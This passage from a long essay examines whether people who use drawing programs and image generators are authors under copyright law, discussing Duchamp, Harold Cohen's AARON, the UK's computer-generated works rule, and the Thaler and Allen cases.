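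He developed the point in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) by imagining a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another, called *Red Square*, is a Moscow landscape. A third is just an object with red paint on it. Danto held that works of art differ from mere things because they are about something, and that how they present it matters. Unlike a urinal in a plumber's shop, *Fountain* is about something, at least partly what counts as art, and it can be witty or insolent.

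Dickie looked to social practice instead. In *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974) he defined a work of art as an artefact that someone, acting on behalf of the art world, has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. The factory had made the artefact, and Duchamp gave it this new status. Richard Wollheim asked whether the people who confer the status have good reasons for doing so. He argued that good reasons would themselves explain why the object is art, so conferring the status would add nothing, and that without good reasons it is hard to see why anyone should care about the status.

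Dickie later gave up the idea of conferring a status. In *The Art Circle* (1984) he said that a work of art is an artefact of a kind made for presentation to an art-world public. Someone who picks up a piece of driftwood and displays it as art has made a new and more complex object by using the wood this way, even if she never cuts it. On this view, Duchamp also made something when he used the urinal as art, though he left the porcelain as it was.

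The two philosophers also disagreed about what viewers can admire in *Fountain*. Dickie suggested that viewers could enjoy its gleaming white surface and oval shape as they might enjoy a sculpture by Brancusi. Danto objected that Duchamp cannot have contributed these qualities, since every other urinal of the same model has them. Danto seems right, and his objection helps to explain why copyright gives Duchamp so little protection. Duchamp contributed mainly an idea to a form that came from the factory, and copyright leaves ideas free for anyone to use.

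Burk calls the readymades "original art, but not original expression". He gives two reasons why copyright would not protect the urinal's form. Its use dictated its shape, and American law protects the design of a useful object only as far as it is separable from the use. Duchamp also had no part in shaping it. He could point to its new position, the signature and the title, but names and short phrases do not qualify, and laying a urinal on its back is very little to base a claim on. Stieglitz had a much easier claim to his photograph, which he lit and framed himself. The replicas that Duchamp authorised in 1964 would not obviously help. Craftsmen shaped them by hand to match the lost urinal, but, as with the computer models of Toyota's cars, skilful copying does not make a form original.

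Burk also argues that copyright exists to encourage people to create new works, and that nobody needed this encouragement to make Duchamp's urinal, which was already for sale. The argument fits the urinal better than it fits a prompter's picture, which would not have existed if she had not asked for it.

### Choosing one picture out of four hundred

Suppose a user asks an image model for three pears on a blue cloth, looks through four hundred results and exhibits one. On Dickie's later theory she has very probably made a work of art, because she has chosen a picture and presented it to a public that understands what such a presentation means. Danto would ask what the work is about. If she shows it as a comment on how alike the four hundred pictures were, her choice expresses a thought that viewers can find if she tells them about the other 399. If she shows it simply as a picture of pears,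 they will look at the light and how the fruit leans. Her choice explains why they are seeing this version, but it doesn't explain why the pear in it leans.

Her choice also differs from Duchamp's in that visitors could see at once that he had not made the urinal, whereas they may well assume that she designed her picture. They can admire her act of choosing only if they know about it, as with the short plan behind a LeWitt wall drawing. Duchamp also said that he picked his readymades with indifference to how they looked. She presumably picked her picture because she liked it, which makes her more like a collector with a good eye. A collector can show taste, and even something of her personality, without being the author of what she collects.

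The U.S. Copyright Office endorses a comment from Columbia University's Kernochan Center that selecting a single output "is not itself a creative act". This is too strong as a claim about art, since *Fountain* was at least a creative act. The claim also needs some defence in copyright law, because judges do protect the selection in a compilation. A user who selects and arranges twenty generated pictures may therefore own the sequence, though not the pictures in it. But a user who selects one picture has made no combination to protect, so a copyright based on her choice would have to cover the picture itself, including everything in it that she did not decide. Even Allen concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

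She could answer that the shells would be on the beach even if no one came looking, while her picture exists because she repeatedly asked for it. That gives her a better case than the beachcomber's, but it shows only that she caused the picture to exist. In Burk's terms, she still has to show that she caused its expression. A gallery could reasonably put her name beside the picture. But in the United States, a visitor who printed it on postcards would probably owe her nothing unless she had repainted part of it or otherwise determined some of what the postcards show.

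## Drawing programs and the British rule for computer-generated works

The painter Harold Cohen also chose among pictures that a computer had made without him. He wrote in *Forty-Five Years Later…* (2007) that he could start his program, AARON, before going to bed and have a hundred new images to look at in the morning. Unlike someone who asks an image model for four hundred pictures of pears, Cohen had written the program himself, and he kept revising it for some forty years.

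Cohen (1928–2016) was an established painter in London and represented Britain at the Venice Biennale in 1966. He based the paintings he showed there on the idea that an artist could devise a set of rules and then follow them almost without thinking. In 1968 he moved to the University of California, San Diego, where a music student offered to teach him programming. By the early 1970s he had a drawing program, which he called AARON.

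### How AARON made a drawing

Cohen wanted to know the minimum condition under which a set of marks works as an image. In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, Cohen (1994) recalls first answering that viewers must believe the marks came from a purposeful act by a person or something like a person. The earliest versions of AARON could do little more than distinguish figure from ground and closed shapes from open ones. But each new line depended on what was already on the paper, which gave the drawings a freehand look that people did not expect from a machine.

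In 1980 Cohen studied how young children scribble, especially the moment when a scribble moves outwards and encloses the rest. He never managed to simulate this, but it suggested having the program first build a "core figure", a kind of scaffold, and then trace a line around it. The shapes suddenly looked much more like things in the world.

Cohen then added rules for bodies and plants. By about 1990, AARON drew a seated person roughly as follows:

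1. The program started from a general plan, such as "seated", and picked values for the posture from ranges that Cohen had set.
2. It placed the body in an imaginary space as a set of points, which Cohen had measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton.
3. It projected the points onto a flat picture and applied rules to work out which parts hid others. For example, if the left wrist was closer to the viewer than the elbow, the elbow was closer than the shoulder, and the wrist lay across the body below shoulder height, then the arm hid the torso.
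4. It joined the points into core figures and traced outlines around them, starting with the nearest part. It also recorded the area that each part covered, so that later lines would stop at its edge.

AARON drew plants in a similar way. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* (2024) explains that the program generated each plant from rules about size, branching and leaves, and stored no descriptions of particular plants.

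Colour took longer, because Cohen found plenty of theory about how people perceive colour and very little about how to use it. He eventually started from what he had long told his students, that a colour's lightness matters more than its hue. By the end of 1992 the program could colour its own drawings on a screen. Cohen used these as sketches for large oil paintings, keeping close to the program's colours in some and changing them a lot in others.

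### Cohen's share and the program's

Audiences in the 1970s asked Cohen who had told AARON what to draw, according to Right Click Save. His answers varied. In 1994 he stressed that the program made its images without his intervention and in a consistent style, but denied that this proved a machine could think or be creative. He told WNYC that AARON was not creative, because a creative act must change its maker's model of the world.

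Cohen gave another answer in *Driving the Creative Machine* (2010), a lecture at the Orcas Center. He said that the creativity lay in a dialogue between him and AARON, and rejected the obvious division of credit, in which he would take it for the program and AARON for the pictures. For decades he had looked at what the program produced, changed the code and looked again. In his last year he was still calling AARON "my collaborator". *Fingerpainting for the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2016) describes how the program made drawings for him to colour with his finger on a seven-foot touch screen.

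"Dialogue" overstates this exchange, since only Cohen could decide to change the rules. AARON could adjust a line to fit the lines around it, but it could not select which of the hundred pictures to print. Cohen conceived the kinds of picture that AARON would make, corrected the program when he disliked the results, and chose what to keep. He set the range of angles an elbow could have, but not the exact angle of a particular elbow. Burk's fictional Pollock, who builds a machine that sprays paint at random, is in a similar position, but Cohen has the better claim to authorship because so many of his rules were about how the picture should look.

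Cohen had less control over a version he described in 2010. It built shapes out of small hexagonal cells, following local rules about where a new cell could attach. When he wrote rules to get an octopus or a fish, the results were hopeless. He got usable shapes only when he stopped thinking about their appearance, and then he either used what came out or abandoned it, as users of image models often do.

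Cohen was unhappy with his new position and felt the dialogue had ended. He began painting over AARON's prints by hand, and later worked out a reason. People can see an elephant in a cloud, he said, but they don't think the cloud means "elephant", because they don't believe anyone intended it. He thought prints with no trace of a hand had a similar problem.

Even so, someone could find out why an arm hid the torso in one of AARON's drawings by reading a rule that Cohen had written. Nobody writes such a rule for an image model. Engineers train it on other people's pictures, and most users had no part in making those pictures or training the model. In its brief against Jason Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Midjourney's training data and starting noise mostly determine what the picture looks like, and calls them "outside forces". The corresponding forces in AARON were largely Cohen's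 own work.

So Cohen's claim depends on his having written and revised the rules, even though he couldn't foresee each picture. A museum visitor who started AARON by pressing a key could not make the same claim, even if her picture was better than his.

### The first official answers

The US Copyright Office faced the problem before Cohen had learned to program. It had already received an application to register a musical composition made by computer, and in the year to June 1965 it received one for an abstract drawing. The Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965) discussed the drawing application under the heading "Authorship by computer". The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then asked in his own annual report whether a person was "basically" the author of such a work and had only used the computer as an aid, or whether a machine had "actually conceived and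 executed" the parts that count as authorship.

The Office's guidance on AI-generated material, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, still begins with this question. American courts have since refused to recognise machines as authors, but that does not settle how much a person must contribute for a work to be "basically" human. AARON also fits neither description well, because Cohen conceived the rules and the program executed the drawings, but nobody conceived any one drawing in detail before it appeared.

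Congress then gave the problem to a commission on new technology, known as CONTU. CONTU's *Final Report* of 1978 found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to anything. It called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and said that the author was obviously the person who uses it. Writing the program did not by itself give someone a claim to the output, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of her book. CONTU concluded that "no special problem" existed and that Congress did not need to act.

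CONTU was confident partly because of a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It cites the letter for the view that computers able to create works independently were too speculative to consider. Cohen had begun AARON as a guest at that laboratory a few years earlier. McCarthy could reasonably have said that AARON was not independent of Cohen, but unlike a typewriter, it drew all night without anyone touching it.

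The commissioners also made copyright depend on at least minimal human creative effort "at the time the work is produced". Cohen made his effort earlier, when he wrote the rules, and might be asleep while his program drew. CONTU treated writing a program as separate from authorship of its output. This requirement better fits someone who uses a computer to arrange shapes on a screen. According to a footnote in the report, the Copyright Office already registered computer music only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production.

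In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, another body that advised Congress, criticised CONTU's comparison of computers with cameras and typewriters. Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, notes that the Office pointed out that programs had become more sophisticated and that computing is interactive. A person who works with a program responds to things she did not put there, while a typist gets back only the letters she types.

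The American law professor Pamela Samuelson compared the possible owners in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986). She quickly dismissed the machine, because copyright is an incentive to make and publish works and machines do not need incentives. The programmer had a better case, because he had made the output possible. But he could already own the copyright in the program and charge people to use it, so giving him the output as well would reward him twice. He would also find it hard to enforce rights in thousands of works he had never seen. Samuelson preferred the user, who causes the work to exist and is in the best position to improve and publish it, even if she has contributed very little.

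This is a good argument about who should own a picture, but it doesn't show that the user is its author, since she could be the most convenient owner of a drawing she did nothing to shape. Samuelson's comparison matters little for Cohen, who was both programmer and user, but much more for image models, where the two are almost always different people.

### Britain's deemed author

In the 1970s, the English judge John Whitford led an official review of copyright that treated computers as tools. In *Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), he had to apply that view to a newspaper competition. Express Newspapers gave readers cards with letters on them and printed grids of letters to check against the cards. A man named Ertel began working out the grids by hand, found that making enough of them would take far too much labour, and wrote computer programs to produce them. The Liverpool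 papers copied the grids and argued that a computer's output had no human author and so no copyright.

Whitford thought that calling the computer the author was like calling a pen, rather than the person holding it, the author of a letter. The computer had carried out Ertel's instructions. The comparison is fair, because Ertel knew exactly what a valid grid was and could have made one with a pencil. It would be less convincing for a program whose results surprised its programmer.

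Three years later, Parliament made a rule for computer-generated works, which section 178 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines as works "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating such a work counts as its author. The minister responsible, Lord Young, told Parliament that this was the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and that it would let people invest in such systems with confidence. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says ministers also had weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems in mind.

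Copyright in these works lasts fifty years from when they were made, while an ordinary author's copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The deemed author also lacks the moral rights that ordinary authors have, such as the right to be named. Parliament evidently did not think this person had really created the work. The Act uses almost the same words about "arrangements" to define the producer of a film, who may organise and pay for everything without choosing any of the shots.

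The leading case on the rule, *Nova v. Mazooma*, is about *Pocket Money*, a coin-operated pool game made by Nova Productions. The player aimed a cue on the screen and chose how hard to hit the ball. Nova claimed that Mazooma Games and another company had copied features of the game. The High Court judge, David Kitchin, first had to decide who was the author of the pictures that appeared during play. The program assembled each picture from stored images, according to what the player did.

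Kitchin decided in 2006 that the programmer, Jones, was the author of the screens. Jones had designed the look of the table, balls and cue, devised the rules for combining them and written the code. To the extent that the screens were computer-generated, he had also made the arrangements necessary to create them. The player was not the author, because he had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had only played the game. Nova still lost because its rivals had taken only ideas. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2007, but the appeal concerned copying, not whether the player was an author.

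*Nova* does not settle who would own a picture from an image model. A user could be in the player's position, since she too operates a system that somebody else built. But unlike the player, who was trying to pot a ball, she is trying to get a certain kind of picture, and her words usually determine its subject. The model's developer also differs from Jones, because nobody at the company drew the pears in her picture or decided how they would look. The UK government thinks the deemed author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This seems right for a general-purpose model, but no court has confirmed it, and the company could argue that training the model was a far more necessary arrangement.

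### An original work that nobody authored

Section 9(3) applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which must be original. In 1988 English judges usually asked whether the author had used enough independent skill and labour. That test would have been hard to apply to a work without an author, but a court could perhaps have counted the labour of making the arrangements.

British courts later adopted the European test, which looks for free and creative choices. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal applied it to charts displayed by a program for people who trade options. Lord Justice Arnold held that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on skill and labour, and should have asked whether the charts were the programmer's own intellectual creation and carried his personal touch. Arnold thought they met this test, though only just, because the programmer had made choices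 about the layout and appearance of the display.

The programmer in *THJ* had made choices, so the charts did not need section 9(3). The section is needed only when nobody's creative choices show in a generated picture, because a person whose choices do show is its author under the ordinary rules. But such a picture seems to fail the test of originality, so on this reading section 9(3) protects nothing.

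The UK government acknowledges the apparent contradiction but doubts that a court would leave the rule without effect, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some. A judge could make the rule usable by applying a different test of originality to computer-generated works, such as whether the computer had copied the work from elsewhere. But "original" would then have two meanings in one Act. The test would also protect pictures with even less human input than the telephone listings in *Feist*, for which people had at least gathered the names.

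### The proposal to remove the rule

In December 2024 the British government began a consultation on copyright and AI, in which it asked whether to keep, clarify or remove section 9(3). It said it would prefer to remove the rule unless people produced enough evidence that it did some good. Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered this part. Of those who answered it in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the rule as it was.

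That figure is a poor measure of public opinion, because many responses followed campaigners' templates and most came from the creative industries. Few AI companies defended the rule in any detail, which is more informative. OpenAI said that removing the rule would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its models' output.

Critics of the rule said that it devalues human work and could help flood the market with generated material. The government argued that investors might have needed protection as an incentive in the 1980s, when such works were difficult and expensive to produce, but that a model can now produce a picture for almost nothing. It also noted that the United States and China attract more investment in AI without a similar rule. This shows that an AI industry can grow without such a rule, though not that the rule is useless, since investors care about many other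 things.

Defenders of the rule replied that people might find AI systems less attractive if they could not protect what they made with them. Others feared that removing the rule would cause confusion. Only about a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, but 41 per cent of these expected some harm. Some people suggested, as a compromise, a right that would require no creativity, like the right in a sound recording, and would last only two to ten years. This would remove the contradiction over originality. It would still need a reason for giving people a monopoly over pictures they can make in seconds, and the consultation produced very little evidence of one.

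In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the rule "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value" and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a commentary on the IPKat blog, describes this as keeping the rule under review with a preference for removal. That is fair, since the report set no date and did not change the law. On 13 October 2026 the chair of the parliamentary committee on culture wrote to a minister that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

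Removing section 9(3) would affect less than either side's arguments might suggest. Generated music and video could keep their protection as sound recordings and films, which British law gives to producers whether or not anyone was creative. People who edit or shape a picture with AI could still be its authors under the ordinary rules. An artist who wrote a drawing program, as Cohen did, could very probably be the author of its pictures too. People who type a short prompt and take the text or still picture that comes back have the most to lose, because section 9(3) may give them fifty years of copyright in it if a court can treat it as original.

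## Thaler v. Perlmutter, a picture with no human author claimed

The United States has no equivalent of section 9(3), so anyone who wants copyright in a picture made by a computer has to show that it has an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to do this by naming the computer system as the author.

### The application that named a machine

On 19 May 2019, Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He listed the system as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created the picture, and cited the Supreme Court's decision on Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde.

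Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but challenged the human authorship requirement, arguing that it was unconstitutional and that court decisions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the matter. He had also filed patent applications naming an AI system as the sole inventor, and lost that case in 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026). He seems to have wanted a ruling about machines, and claiming a share in the picture himself would have made the case a poor test.

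In the trial court, Thaler added a new argument, that the picture could have copyright because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The judge held in 2023 that he had given up this argument. A court that reviews an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency had a chance to answer, and Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked alone. In his opening brief on appeal, he wrote about ten pages on the argument but only one sentence on the finding that he had raised it too late. The appeal judges held that one sentence was not enough, so they never considered whether building and running the machine had made him the author.

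Thaler might have lost on that argument too. He told Mayer Brown's lawyers that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. This is hard to reconcile with having "provided instructions", unless he meant building and training the system. Harold Cohen had spent decades writing rules for how AARON's pictures should look. Thaler would have needed to show that he had made comparable decisions, and he described none in his application.

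### Seven reasons from the Copyright Act

Judge Patricia Millett wrote the appeal decision, the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), for the federal appeals court in Washington. She held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author. Congress did not define "author" in the Act, so she worked out the meaning from other provisions:

1. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
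2. Its term usually depends on when the author dies, and machines do not have lives.
3. When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel earlier transfers of the copyright.
4. An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign a document.
5. Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
6. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, but "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything".
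7. Where the Act mentions machines, the context shows that they are tools, which people own, service and repair.

Millett acknowledged that no single item on this list is a condition of authorship. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married American women wrote books that qualified for copyright, although they could not legally own the copyright themselves. She argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout the Act, for example, the reference to an author's widow would make no sense.

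Some of Millett's points are weaker than others, including the one about how long copyright lasts. When an employer counts as the author, copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Millett said that these periods approximate a human life, but they also show that Congress could set a term that doesn't depend on anyone's death. The UK Parliament did the same when it gave computer-generated works fifty years of protection. Still, Congress set no such term for works by machines, which supports her reading of what it meant in 1976.

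Millett found more support in the Copyright Office's practice. In 1973 the Office's manual already required that a work owe its origin to a human agent, and judges generally presume that when Congress re-enacts a word with a settled meaning, it keeps that meaning. CONTU's report calling the computer an "inert instrument" came out two years after the Act, too late to influence it, so Millett also cited summaries of the commission's earlier meetings, in which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. The summaries are evidence that people took human authorship for granted, but not that anyone had considered computer authorship and rejected it.

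Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". This is close to Justice Miller's definition in Sarony, except that Miller wrote "he" rather than "one". Millett replied that judges must determine how Congress used a word in a particular law, and that finding a suitable dictionary definition is not enough.

### Thaler's arguments from employment and incentives

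Under the work-made-for-hire rule, an employer counts as the author of what an employee creates on the job, and the employer is often a company. Thaler argued that authors therefore need not be human. He also argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture.

Millett answered the first argument from the Act's wording, which says an employer is "considered the author". She took "considered" to mean that a human being creates the work and the law immediately treats the employer as its author. This reading relies heavily on one word, but it fits how the rule operates. In the dispute over James Earl Reid's sculpture, everyone assumed that a person had made the figures and argued only about whether he was an employee.

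The second argument failed because the rule only transfers an existing copyright. The trial judge reasoned that the machine had no copyright to pass on to Thaler, even if he employed it. The Copyright Office had given a simpler reason, that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract.

Thaler also warned that people would have less reason to build and use creative machines if the results had no protection. Like Pamela Samuelson, Millett replied that machines do not respond to incentives. Incentives do matter to the people who use machines, but the human authorship requirement does not stop them from claiming works they make with AI's help. She added that Congress could change the rule if it did discourage new work.

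Millett's point about users is weaker than the rest of her argument, because she assumes that people who work with AI can often qualify as authors but declined to say how much they must contribute. If judges eventually agree with the Copyright Office that a prompt alone is not enough, Thaler's warning will apply to many pictures. It would still be an argument for changing the law, and the Office told Congress in 2025 that it saw no need to.

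### Why the Supreme Court's refusal is not a ruling

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2025. The question in his petition, reproduced in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, was about AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", which might have covered many pictures made from prompts. The government's answer, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), confined the question to an image for which Thaler had named no human author. Crouch (2026) observes in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* that this left the harder questions about people working with AI for later cases.

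On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) notes that the justices did not comment. The Court chooses most of its cases, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to hear one. They may refuse because they think the lower court was right, because they see no urgent disagreement among the appeals courts, or because they would prefer a case with better facts. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Urges Supreme Court to Deny Cert in Thaler’s Latest Bid* (2026), the government had urged them to refuse because the ruling was correct and did not conflict with any other court's. Nobody outside the Court knows whether either argument persuaded them.

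The refusal ended Thaler's case and left Millett's decision in place. That decision binds federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., but the judge in Jason Allen's case in Colorado is free to disagree with it.

### Spirits, wildflowers and a macaque

Millett cited three earlier cases to support a human authorship requirement. None involved a machine, and some support it more strongly than others.

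The first is about the *Urantia Book*, a scripture of more than 2,000 pages that its followers attribute to celestial beings. The followers believed that these beings spoke through a patient of William Sadler, a Chicago psychiatrist. In 1990 a reader named Kristen Maaherra began giving away the whole text on computer disks, and the foundation that published the book sued her. Both sides agreed that the words came from celestial beings. Maaherra argued that the book therefore had no human author and no copyright.

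In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit declined to decide where the revelations came from. It agreed with Maaherra that copyright does not exist to protect "creations of divine beings" and that some human creativity was necessary, but it found enough of it in Sadler's circle, whose members had chosen the questions they put to the spirits. Those questions had shaped how the answers were arranged. The court therefore protected the book as a compilation and ruled against Maaherra.

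People who write prompts might like this decision, since Sadler's followers got a copyright by asking questions. Rbee (1998), in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, predicted that courts that followed it would usually give copyright in computer-generated works to the program's user. But Rbee thought the judges had looked too quickly at what the followers did. The trial judge had found that the supposed spirits chose which questions to consider, and that the followers asked their questions in response to existing papers.

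In *Michael Foundation, Inc. v. Urantia Foundation* (2003), another dispute over the same book, however, both sides agreed that the patient had composed the text. He had written 196 papers by hand and asked the group for questions, and there was evidence that its members changed only his spelling and capitalization. The jury decided that the book was a single work, not a compilation, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the verdict. The court also rejected the foundation's claim that the group had commissioned the book by supplying the questions. The patient's heirs had never renewed his copyright, so on this view anyone could copy the book.

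The 2003 decision is not binding precedent, and it depended on the rules for renewing old copyrights, but it shows how weak a copyright based on questions may be once somebody examines where the answers came from. Even the 1997 decision protected only a human arrangement, so it would help someone who edits a book of generated answers more than someone who wants to own a single answer.

The second case concerned *Wildflower Works*, a garden that the artist Chapman Kelley designed in 1984 for Grant Park in Chicago. He and his team planted between 200,000 and 300,000 seedlings there. Kelley later sued the Chicago Park District under a federal law that protects works of visual art. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the garden was neither authored nor fixed in a stable form, because "gardens are planted and cultivated,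 not authored". The court also wrote that authors must be human.

Kelley claimed human authorship of a garden he had planned, and he lost because the judges attributed its form to nature. His case is therefore less useful against Thaler than it looks, but it may be more useful against people who write prompts. Young and Terrone compared working with Midjourney to gardening in order to defend its users, but the comparison may hurt those users in a copyright case. Picker (2011) points out that Kelley and his gardeners kept shaping the garden for years, cutting some plants back and adding others. A user who revises a picture in stages can also claim to have kept shaping the work.

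Critics of the *Kelley* ruling thought it too broad. A group of volunteer lawyers for artists objected to its treatment of art made from living materials, according to the Center for Art Law's *VLA Files an Amicus Brief in Support of Kelley* (2011). *Shape shifters*, a journal article about living art, argues that the judges distorted the legal definition of fixation and may have assumed that a garden cannot be a work. The ruling on fixation would not be a problem for someone who makes an image by prompting, because an image file does not grow as a garden does.

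The third and best-known case began in 2011, when the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. A crested macaque called Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater on Naruto's behalf for publishing them. A trial judge ruled in 2016 that Naruto was not an author under the Copyright Act.

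The Ninth Circuit decided *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) on narrower grounds, holding that animals cannot sue for copyright infringement because Congress has never plainly said that they can. It added that words in the Act such as "widow" and "legitimate" children imply humanity. Millett wrote only that this decision "strongly implied" a human authorship requirement.

Naruto lost, but the judges did not need to decide whether Slater was the author. Mintz's *Monkey See, Monkey Sue Doesn’t Fly Under US Copyright Law* (2016) reports that PETA said an author is usually the person who sets up the picture and presses the shutter, and Slater's lawyers replied that he had set it up. The Art Law Report suggests that an artist who gives a monkey a camera might be the author of the resulting photograph. If Slater had fixed the background, lens and light in advance, he would have had much the same claim to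 authorship as Sarony, who had Benjamin Richardson operate the camera.

### The user's claim after the ruling

Thaler's case settled, at least in the D.C. Circuit, that a machine cannot be an author. It did not settle whether a person who uses a machine can be the author of what it produces, and Millett wrote that disagreements about that question were "neither here nor there" in this case. The machine's failure to qualify does not by itself make its user the author or count against the user's claim, just as Naruto's defeat did not count against Slater's.

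The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because an applicant can name as author the person who created, operated or used the AI. I think this underestimates what applicants have to show, since Millett noted that the Copyright Office had refused to protect the generated images in a comic book even though the application listed a human author. Thaler would have avoided this defeat by naming himself as the author, but he would then have had to explain what he contributed.

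### Whether an author needs a mind

Only one of Millett's seven reasons why a machine cannot be an author, the one about joint authors' intentions, depends on whether it can think. Several of the others are about legal capacity. A company can own property, sign a contract through its officers and have a domicile, without any mind apart from those of its staff. If legal capacity were enough, Congress could make a machine a possible author by letting it own property.

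But Millett did not treat legal capacity as enough for authorship. On her reading, a company is treated as the author only after a human being has created something. Full legal capacity isn't necessary either, since married women could be authors even when they could not own their copyrights.

Having a mind does not seem to be enough for copyright under the Act. Naruto presumably had one, and Slater asked in his book whether the macaque's smile was a sign of self-awareness. Millett also considered Data, the android in *Star Trek*, whose intelligence she called comparable to a human's. She left machines like him for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with if they ever appear. The law would probably have to change before a thinking machine could be an author.

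Her reasons show that Congress wrote the Act for human beings, who normally have minds, families and legal rights all at once, but not which of these matters to making a picture. Having a widow or a nationality plainly doesn't, since neither affects the picture itself.

Older decisions better support the view that authorship requires a mind. Miller upheld Sarony's copyright because the portrait came from his "own original mental conception", and *Feist* requires some creativity. The Supreme Court based both decisions on the Constitution, which Millett chose not to interpret. Human beings can also fail these tests. Dan Burk's sleepwalking Pollock has a nationality and could have heirs, but Burk does not count him as an author. Thaler also satisfies everything on Millett's list, but he would still have had to show that something in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* came from him.

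## Allen v. Perlmutter, a picture made with 624 prompts

Jason Allen named himself as the only author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. When the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, he described his part in great detail, whereas Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the author of his picture and described no creative decisions of his own. Allen's lawsuit raises the question Judge Millett left open of how much of a generated picture a person must decide to become its author.

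### From the first prompt to the finished picture

Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, says that he began by imagining women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera before an audience in a grand theatre, with a large round window onto the world outside. He typed a description into Midjourney, which returned four pictures about a minute later. He worked out which of his instructions had taken effect, reworded the prompt to stress whatever was missing, and tried again. He did this 624 times. He estimates that the work took about 114 hours, allowing one minute to generate each batch and ten minutes to study it.

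The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2026 brief describes some further steps at the end of Allen's process. He used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which makes four new pictures similar in style and composition to an existing one, and accepted one of the results. He enlarged it with Midjourney's own upscaler, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with a program called Gigapixel AI. Allen's complaint puts Gigapixel before Photoshop, but the order makes little difference. He concedes that the finished work includes the Midjourney picture, and the Office found that the two have nearly identical figures, poses, composition and lighting.

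Nobody outside Allen's side seems to have seen the prompts. He told the Office that they covered things including the subject, tone, colours, composition and period, but he would not disclose their wording. He said that revealing them might be like explaining a magic trick, which then seems far less impressive. He may have had good commercial reasons for withholding them, but without them the court cannot check how much of the picture he asked for.

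Allen's account of what he imagined doesn't fill the gap, because the complaint describes it in two ways. In one part the women wear space helmets and perform for an audience, and in another they have "orbs for heads" and stare through a portal. An artist's idea can reasonably change over 114 hours, but Allen wants the court to treat the picture as the realisation of a particular idea, so it matters which one he had.

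### A refusal over a disclaimer

Allen applied for registration on 21 September 2022 without mentioning AI. But the picture had made national news, and the examiner asked how he had used Midjourney. The examiner concluded that Allen had not authored the image Midjourney produced, but had contributed some authorship by editing it. The Office was willing to register his edits if he filed a disclaimer, a statement naming the material that an applicant did not author and does not claim. A disclaimer can be as short as "some preexisting material". A publisher who registers an old novel with a new introduction also has to file one.

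Allen declined to make the disclaimer, and the Office refused registration three times, the last in September 2023. A disclaimer would have left him owning only his edits, and anyone could have copied the women, the hall and the window as Midjourney had rendered them. Allen complains of a reproduction for sale on Etsy and of an Australian, Adrian Elton, who put the whole picture into a work of his own. Elton wrote that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred".

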